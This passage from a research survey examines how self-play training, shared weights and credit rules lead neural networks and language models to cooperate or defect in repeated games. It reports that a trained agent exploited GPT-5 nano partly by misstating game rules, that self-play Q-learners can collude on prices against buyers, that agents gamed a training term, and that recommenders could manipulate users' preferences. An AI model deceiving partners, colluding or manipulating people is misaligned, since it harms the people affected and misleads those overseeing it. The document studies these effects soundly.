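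With four probabilities, the own-return update no longer has to point exactly along the welfare gradient or against it. Training can enter and leave the region where cooperation rises. In one of LaPorte and colleagues' examples, cooperation rises from zero to an intermediate level, falls, and then rises to 100%. A falling return curve in such a game doesn't mean the run will end in defection.

LaPorte and colleagues also followed the path from each of the 6,561 points until it either settled or reached the boundary, where at least one probability is 0 or 1:

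| End of the path | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (always cooperates after CC) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (always defects after DD) | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| Inside the boundary | 387 | 6% |

The third row gives little information about where training would end, because the calculation stopped as soon as a path reached the boundary. Training that instead moved invalid probabilities back to the nearest valid ones would let the policy continue along the boundary, perhaps to full cooperation or full defection.

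LaPorte and colleagues prove that inside the boundary, the four gradients vanish together only at equalizers, which are policies that give the opponent the same payoff whatever it does. These fixed points correspond to the line r = 1/3 above, and they are Nash equilibria because no agent can change its own return by deviating.

They also find a symmetry between cooperation and defection. Changing the sign of every payoff makes training run backwards. Adding a suitable constant to the payoffs, which doesn't affect training, and swapping the names of the two actions then restores the original game. Every training path therefore has a mirror image that runs in reverse with cooperation and defection exchanged. This holds for any game in which, as in the running game, cooperation has the same cost and benefit whatever the other player does.

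As a result, wherever full cooperation is stable, the mirror-image policy of full defection is unstable. For example, among reactive policies in the running game, full cooperation is stable for q below 2/3, while full defection is stable only for p below 1/3. Training still led to defection from two-thirds of random starting points, even though full cooperation is stable over the wider range.

### Cooperation that only small changes leave intact

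Training can settle on full cooperation at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. For example, a network might always cooperate after CC, DC and DD, but cooperate with probability 0.6 after CD, when it has cooperated and the other agent has defected. Two copies of this network that start by cooperating will cooperate forever.

The update depends on how an agent's return changes if it occasionally defects after CC and otherwise behaves as before. That agent gains 1 by defecting and then cooperates again, because its policy cooperates after DC. The other agent retaliates with probability 0.4, which lowers the first agent's return by an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Further retaliation may follow, but defecting still lowers the first agent's return overall, so the update raises the probability of cooperating after CC to its limit of 1.

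An agent that defected in *every* round would earn 3.14 per round instead of 3, because the other agent would keep returning to cooperation and would cooperate in 71% of rounds.

Training would have to change what the agent does both after CC and after DC to find this improvement. Changing only the response to DC makes no difference, because DC never occurs while both agents cooperate after CC. If only the response to CC changes, the agent defects but then makes the apology that renders defection unprofitable. The game with the closed door had the same trap, and the theorem of Zhang, Ren and Li rules it out only if every state occurs with positive probability.

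LaPorte and colleagues derive the exact condition for this kind of local stability. It is weaker than the condition for a Nash equilibrium, which earlier research had established, so policies that can change only in small steps can sustain cooperation in more ways than policies that face every possible deviation. But this cooperation is less secure for a trainer. If the agents sometimes defect by accident, they begin to reach the state after DC, and in the example the update then lowers the probability of apologising.

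*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) suggests that such boundary points are common. It proves that a gradient learner facing a fixed opponent whose four probabilities are chosen at random almost always ends with a policy that cooperates forever once it has cooperated, defects forever once it has defected, or never randomises. Many of the learner's remaining probabilities may then apply to situations that no longer occur.

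### Longer memories and changing payoffs

The number of probabilities to train grows from 4 with one remembered round to 16 with two and 64 with three. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, prove that the symmetry between cooperation and defection survives for any number of remembered rounds. They also split the payoffs into a part that both players share and a competitive part, which one player gains at the other's expense. Tit-for-tat is always a fixed point of the competitive part. Against tit-for-tat, both players cooperate equally often in the long run, so neither can outscore the other.

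*Adaptive dynamics of alternating Prisoner's Dilemma with memory N* (2026) finds, in a worked case, that when players take turns and remember one round, the fixed points inside the boundary again form a plane. Switching from simultaneous to alternating moves therefore doesn't remove the large set of possible endpoints.

Glynatsi and colleagues consider policies that count how often the other agent cooperated in the last n rounds. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if each defection in memory lowers the policy's probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). With two remembered rounds in the running game, the policy could cooperate with probability 1 after two cooperative moves, 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. No opponent could then gain by deviating, even one with a longer memory. Such policies can sustain cooperation, but own-return training may not reach them.

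Sometimes the agents' behaviour also changes the payoffs, for example when defection uses up a shared resource. Mandal and colleagues combine such a resource with reactive policies. For any payoffs in a two-action game, p and q still change in the ratio q : (1 − p), multiplied by a common factor whose sign determines whether they rise or fall. This factor depends on both the policy and the current state of the resource, so training can reverse direction as the resource grows or shrinks. In some cases, cooperation and the resource rise and fall in a stable cycle, so the average return may never become constant, even without noise.

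Their results also suggest how many rounds an episode needs for the endless game to be a useful approximation. In their model, cooperation rates and payoffs usually come within 5% of their long-run values in fewer than ten rounds. Agents that respond very strongly to each other take longer, because the effect of the opening moves is multiplied by r each round and so fades more slowly when r is close to 1.

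### Why a diverse population can do better

Some simulations of evolution reach cooperation much more often than the gradient calculations suggest. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates populations whose members imitate successful players and sometimes switch to a new random policy. With 1,000 players and a 1% mutation rate, populations using policies that remember one round reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many of these games.

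Mutations in Nowak's model can jump anywhere in the range of policies, whereas gradient training moves in small steps. A population can also hold different policies at the same time. When almost everyone defects, a few players with policies close to tit-for-tat can earn more by cooperating with one another, and others then copy them. Agents that share weights can't form such a cluster, because any update to the weights changes every agent's policy.

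Cooperation in these populations usually ends because players gradually become too forgiving. A shared network has the same weakness. At p = 1, the expected update to q is zero because the other agent never defects, so nothing keeps q below 2/3. If training on other tasks or sampling noise pushes q above that limit, own-return credit begins to lower cooperation.

Separate learners that make only small changes to their policies also do badly. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of learners that try small random changes and keep those that raise their own return. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation. Pairs that started by always defecting never left mutual defection, whatever the benefit. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware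 Basin Entry* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary policy gradient leaves cooperation close to its lowest level in the repeated game.

In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, changing just one of the two learners made most runs cooperative. The new learner raises the pair's total return when both earn about the same, and otherwise reduces the gap between their returns. It learns to cooperate conditionally, so its selfish partner earns more by cooperating. Two copies of one network can't take on these different roles if they receive the same inputs and the same kind of credit.

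### Q-learners that share one table

The results so far concern training that adjusts the probabilities of actions. Learning the *value* of each action can instead lead to cooperation, even from a policy of always defecting. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for two copies that share one table of values. The work is motivated by pricing, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for buyers.

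The table stores an estimated value for each action after each outcome of the previous round. Each copy takes the action with the higher value, except with a small probability ε, when it takes the other. After each round, the algorithm moves the value of the first copy's action towards that copy's own reward plus γ times the highest value available in the next round. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The update does not use the second copy's reward.

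The cooperative policy in their theorem is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects once against Pavlov gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, when both defect, and then both cooperate again. Pavlov is therefore an equilibrium in the running game if 2γ is greater than 1. The general condition is γ > c/(b − c), which *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also derives for agents with separate tables that rarely explore. Both papers find two other symmetric equilibria among policies that never randomise: always defecting, and grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

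Suppose that γ is 0.6 and ε is zero, and that both copies have just defected. The table begins with these values for the running game:

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

After a mixed round, defecting also has the higher value, so the network initially always defects. Learning then goes through three stages:

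1. Both copies keep defecting. This is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 5. When it drops below 4, both copies switch to cooperating in that situation.
2. The copies now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4.375. When it drops below 6, both copies begin to cooperate there too.
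3. Both copies cooperate in every round. The value of doing so rises towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, and the policy no longer changes.

The copies share a table, see the same outcome and always take the action with the higher value, so they always make the same move and switch at the same time. The payoffs of 4 and 0 therefore never occur, and the algorithm compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Its estimates include the effect of both copies changing together, although they use only one copy's reward. Policy gradient with separate sampling doesn't link the copies' moves in this way, so a network that starts from always defecting stays there.

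With γ = 0.6 in the running game, the proof requires the value of cooperating after mutual defection to start between 2.5 and 4.375, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation to start between 4.375 and 7.5. This second value must also exceed the starting value of defecting after mutual defection. In Bertrand and colleagues' tests on a similar game, breaking any one of the corresponding conditions prevented the network from reaching Pavlov. Their result shows only that Q-learning *can* leave mutual defection.

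Exploration weakens the link between the copies, because one may defect at random while the other cooperates. Bertrand and colleagues prove that cooperation still emerges with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. In 100 runs for each setting, cooperation was common when both were low, but it never emerged with an exploration rate of ε = 0.2. This fits Weng and Lee's finding that more exploration destroyed cooperation among agents sharing a value network.

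A neural network's initial values are harder to set than a table's. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained a small network against a random opponent, which taught it to always defect. They then had it play against itself while they reduced exploration from 50% to 1%, and it learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 training steps. They consider self-play the main limitation of their proof, but cooperation may not require it. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables kept switching between policies but still cooperated most of the time.

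## What have experiments with neural networks and language models found?

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested the theory almost directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models in self-play on three repeated games in which each player gains by being greedy, but both do better if neither is. When each player was credited with its own return, every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the most complicated game, they also tried crediting each player with the sum of both returns, and the same algorithm produced almost perfect cooperation.

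### One adapter for both players

Piche and colleagues freeze the language model and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights about 0.1% the size of the model. They explain that both players use the same adapter, although the paper's notation gives each player its own parameters. The players differ only in their prompts, which call one Alice and the other Bob. The appendix lists self-play among the settings for all three games.

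The training objective, also in the appendix, is the own-return update. For each round, it multiplies the log-probabilities of the words a player produced by that player's own return from that round on, minus a baseline. The baseline is the same player's average return in a group of other games with the same random seed, and therefore the same randomly drawn values. Because the baseline leaves out the current game, it reduces noise without adding the cross effect. Piche and colleagues call the algorithm multi-agent GRPO.

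Each game lasts ten rounds, and each player sees the other's action after every round. The first game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. This game is probably in a language model's training data, so the prompt leaves out its name and calls the two actions A and B.

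In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player. The players value at least one kind differently, and both know all the values. They simultaneously propose how many items of each kind to keep. If their claims to a kind add up to more than ten, they split those ten items in proportion to their claims.

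The third game, Trust-and-Split, uses the same rule for ten coins but hides what the coins are worth. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player may send one message before both make their proposals.

Apart from its messages, Trust-and-Split has the same structure as the running game, but with a bigger gift. Suppose the player with the winning hand claims all ten coins. If the other player claims none, the winner gets 100 points. If the other player also claims ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other player. By holding back, the player with the losing hand therefore gives up 5 points and the winner gains 50. Each player has the losing hand half the time, so a player who cooperates gives up an average of 2.5 points per round and the other player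 gains 25. The gain is ten times what the cooperating player gives up, compared with three times in the running game.

### What the two credit rules produced

The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The numbers in brackets follow from the rules if cooperative agents always claim everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing hand, while greedy agents always claim everything.

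| | Other trained on summed returns | Other trained on own returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained on summed returns** | 49.9 (50) | 17.5 (25) |
| **Agent trained on own returns** | 50.6 (52.5) | 27.5 (27.5) |

An agent earns more with the greedy policy whichever partner it has, though only 0.7 points more with a cooperative partner. Yet two greedy agents each earn 22.4 points less than two cooperative ones, a loss of almost half. Only the reward credited to each player differed between the two cases, while the algorithm and the game stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence available that the credit rule decides the outcome.

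The cooperative agents do badly against greedy ones. Aghajohari and colleagues had warned that training agents on shared rewards makes them cooperate constantly but doesn't teach them to give a partner any reason to cooperate in return. The measured 17.5 is even lower than unconditional cooperation should earn. The two agents' combined points also fall short of the figures in brackets, so some coins must have gone to the player who valued them less, or to nobody.

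Piche and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to the greedy level, while the Qwen models briefly rose above it before falling back.

The rules of Trust-and-Split may explain this rise and fall. If both players always claim five coins, they average 27.5 points. Claiming one more coin then earns about 5 points with the winning hand and 0.5 with the losing hand, so the incentive to claim more is ten times stronger with the winning hand. Once the player with the winning hand claims ten while the other still claims five, the coins divide 6.7 to 3.3 and the average rises to 35. But a player still gains by claiming more with the losing hand, and once both players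 always claim ten, the average falls back to 27.5.

The trained agents truthfully told each other which hand they held but still claimed all the coins. In Split No-Comm, they also claimed as much as they could of every item, including those worth more to the other player.

### A term that returns favours

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with a method that takes the other player's learning into account. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* as a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what its opponents learn.

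The method changes only the number that multiplies a player's log-probabilities. Let Aₜ be the player's advantage in round t, which is its return from that round on minus the baseline, and let Bₜ be the other player's advantage. The credit for the player's move becomes

Aₜ + wₜ · Bₜ, where wₜ = βγ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ.

The sum runs over the earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. In the one-shot game, the trainer chose a constant weight w on the other agent's return. Here the weight wₜ changes from round to round. If the player has done better than in comparable games, usually because the other has cooperated, wₜ is positive and training reinforces moves that help the other player. If the player has done worse, wₜ is negative and training reinforces moves that harm the other player. The extra term therefore partly accounts for a move's effect on the other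 player's return, which own-return credit leaves out.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents earned 1.0 per round without this term and 2.96 with it. Constant mutual defection yields 1 per round, and constant mutual cooperation yields 3. The successful agents played tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, pairs reached about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with each other and with the agents trained on summed returns, but almost always defected against greedy partners.

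The method also kept a buffer of old copies of the adapter, and in half of the training games the opponent was one of these copies instead of the current version. The buffer had no noticeable effect on training with own returns or with summed returns. It also didn't help when Piche and colleagues kept it and set β to zero, which they tested with three random seeds (separate training runs with different random numbers). That makes sense, because the update still contains only the own effect.

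The results with the extra term were less reliable than the averages suggest. Piche and colleagues summarise them as success in six of eight seeds, but their appendix describes different failures in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one seed was unstable. In Split No-Comm, two seeds stayed at the payoff of persistent defection and another drifted slightly below the maximum. In Trust-and-Split, two seeds ended in constant defection. In the poor runs, the probabilities used for training eventually stopped matching those of the software that generated the text, and the models' language deteriorated until they often failed to follow the required answer format. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the training software rather than the game.

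The strength β of the extra term must also be chosen carefully. The term multiplies two advantages, so it can be large when both are negative, and Piche and colleagues found that agents could increase it by making their own results worse. They chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

### Was greedy play inevitable?

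Repeated games can have cooperative equilibria as well as greedy ones. The greedy results show which equilibrium training reached from these starting points, but they don't by themselves show that training on each agent's own return had to lead there.

Two further experiments suggest that it didn't. In both, Piche and colleagues trained an agent on its own return in Trust-and-Split against an opponent whose weights never changed. In one, the opponent was GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. After about 150 training steps the agent began to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. They ran this experiment only once because of the cost of using the commercial model. In the other, the agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model.

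The other opponent was an agent trained with the extra term, which had learned to retaliate. Own-return training against this opponent led to cooperation, averaged over six seeds, although the same credit rule had produced greed in self-play. Own-return credit can therefore teach a language model to cooperate if its partner already responds strongly enough to its behavior. In self-play, the partner is a copy whose responses change with every update.

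Piche and colleagues used only the six agents with the highest joint payoff as opponents, leaving out the failed seeds. Their test therefore shows what happens against a successful reciprocator, but not how often the method produces one.

The size of the gift makes the greedy results in self-play more surprising. If agents in an endless version of Trust-and-Split responded to each other's last choice like the reactive policies in the previous section, cooperating would increase an agent's own return once it raised the other's chance of cooperating by more than 10 percentage points. The threshold in the running game was 33 percentage points. On this account, the language models must have responded very little to each other when training began, or stopped responding early in training. Measuring how much an untrained model's proposals depend on its partner's last proposal would test this directly.

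The fixed number of rounds raises a possible objection. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't reveal how many rounds there will be, but every training game has ten, so a network that can count the earlier rounds in its input could learn which round is the last. Cooperation would then unravel from the last round back to the first, for the reason given in the previous section, and greedy play would indeed be inevitable for agents that reached equilibrium.

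The direct gain from knowing which round is last is small, however. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent earns 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in the last round, and 14 by always defecting. For knowledge of the end to destroy cooperation from the first round, defection would have to spread backward from the last round, one round at a time.

Piche and colleagues also report no difference between games of fixed and random length. When the length is random, no round is certain to be the last, so tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium at the discount factor of 0.9 used in the prisoner's dilemma. If the language models become greedy in those games too, knowing which round is last can't be the main reason. More likely, own-return training on shared weights moved them away from the cooperative equilibria before their responses were strong enough to give cooperation the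 higher return.

Both players used one adapter throughout these experiments, so the results cannot separate the effect of the credit rule from any effect of sharing weights. A comparison with two separate adapters would take little compute, since a run of the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on a single graphics processor.

### What smaller networks had already shown

Agents with separate weights produced the same result long before language models. Piche and colleagues trace it to *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that small neural networks tended to learn to defect. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues showed that policy-gradient learners did too. Aghajohari and colleagues find the outcome surprising at first sight, because tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium and gives each agent a higher return.

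Foerster and colleagues used the term "naive" for learners that treat their opponents as fixed, and proposed an alternative named LOLA. Suppose two agents have weights θ and φ. A naive learner improves its return at (θ, φ), while a LOLA agent improves its return at (θ, φ + Δφ), where Δφ is the step a naive opponent would take next. Since that step depends on how the first agent plays, differentiating through it rewards play that leads the opponent to learn cooperation. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

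LOLA accounts for how one agent's behaviour influences another agent's *learning*. This differs from the cross effect of shared weights, where a step changes the other copy immediately because both copies are the same network. LOLA would be difficult to use for language models because, according to Piche and colleagues, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. They chose the method of Duque and colleagues because it had already worked in complex games.

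Researchers have since applied self-play on one adapter with own-return credit to bargaining. AnvaMiba's *Qwen3-8B Bargaining-Agent LoRA Adapters* provides adapters from a 2026 study by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen in which a buyer and a seller negotiate over several rounds. Some adapters learn one role against the unchanged base model, while others learn both roles through self-play. The reward is the trained agent's own normalised gain, or zero if there is no deal. The players compete over the price but both lose if they fail to agree, so own-return credit would reduce their total return mainly by making deals fail. Comparing the two kinds of adapter could show what changes when the partner learns too.

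### Nine hundred agents on one network

The experiment by Weng and Lee, in which 900 agents on a grid share one network, offers some evidence that sharing can help cooperation. Each agent receives 1 point when it and a neighbour both cooperate and 0 when both defect. A lone cooperator loses D, and a lone defector gets 1 + D. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by D and raises its neighbour's by 1 + D. Weng and Lee varied D from 0.1 to 0.4. At these values, a cooperator gives up less relative to what its neighbour gains than in the running game, where the ratio is equivalent to D = 0.5.

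When exploration was low, agents sharing one network kept cooperating at a high rate even though defecting earned a higher reward in any single round. Cooperation fell as exploration increased, and it fell less when ten groups of agents each had their own network. But the ten groups also cooperated much less than the single-network agents at low exploration, so Weng and Lee had to set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for them, compared with 55% for the single network. The milder decline is therefore weak evidence against sharing.

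A possible reason, given earlier for Q-learners that share a table, is that agents that rarely explore usually act alike, so the network has few rounds from which to learn that defecting against a cooperator brings a higher return than cooperating.

Weng and Lee instead think cooperation collapsed because a single network can't cope with the changing and contradictory experience of so many agents. They found that the difference between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased, and that its internal representations of the two actions became harder to tell apart. They argue that incentives can't be the cause, because cooperation collapsed even when the payoffs stayed the same.

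In a repeated game, an agent's incentive to cooperate depends on both the payoffs and how reliably its neighbours respond. Exploration replaces some of those responses with random moves, so cooperating earns less in later rounds even though the payoff table has not changed.

Another test by Weng and Lee fits both explanations. They gave the network the current amount of exploration and the progress of training as additional inputs. With both inputs, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of declining. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration. Weng and Lee conclude that the original network lacked the information to interpret its observations. With the added inputs, the network can also learn that cooperation brings higher returns late in training, when exploration is low and the neighbours respond more reliably.

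Random networks in which every agent had four neighbours gave nearly the same curve as the grid, although Weng and Lee write in their abstract that random networks of neighbours eliminate cooperation. Only small-world networks, which include some long-range connections, had little cooperation at every level of exploration. Grids with up to 2,500 agents behaved much like the one with 900.

### A dilemma with one's future self

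Training can also leave out an action's effect on the same agent's later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, considers a content recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The system is meant to raise its score by making better predictions, but it could also do so through recommendations that change who uses the service or what they like, because some users are easier to predict than others. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

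In one of their tests, short-sighted learners face a prisoner's dilemma with their own future selves. With the running game's numbers, cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 1 and raises its next reward by 3. If training credits each action only with the immediate reward, the learner defects. It then earns 1 per step, although it could earn 3 by always cooperating.

Selection between training runs can bring the omitted effect back. Suppose a trainer runs several such learners side by side and regularly replaces the ones that earn the least total reward with copies of the best. A learner that happens to cooperate earns more in total, so the trainer copies it. Selection therefore favors behavior that raises future reward, even though each learner's own updates still leave future reward out. Krueger and colleagues warn more generally that changing the learning algorithm or the training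 regime can reveal a previously hidden incentive.

A trainer who keeps the self-play run with the highest average return selects for welfare in a similar way. This works only if some runs cooperate more than others. Piche and colleagues found that plain own-return training produced greedy agents in every model family they tested, so such a trainer would have had little to choose from.

A learner's present action changes the situation its future self will face. The same learner receives the later reward, so counting rewards over a longer period is enough to include the missing effect. Simultaneous copies in a one-shot game, however, don't influence each other's actions. They are linked only because one update changes both. The reward for one copy's cooperation goes to the other copy, so a longer horizon makes no difference. Even in the repeated games of Piche and colleagues, where training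 did count later rewards, the copies learned to be greedy.

Krueger and colleagues want the recommender's incentive to stay hidden, because acting on it could mean manipulating people's preferences. They therefore see selection that restores the omitted effect as a danger, but a trainer who wants the copies to cooperate might use it deliberately.
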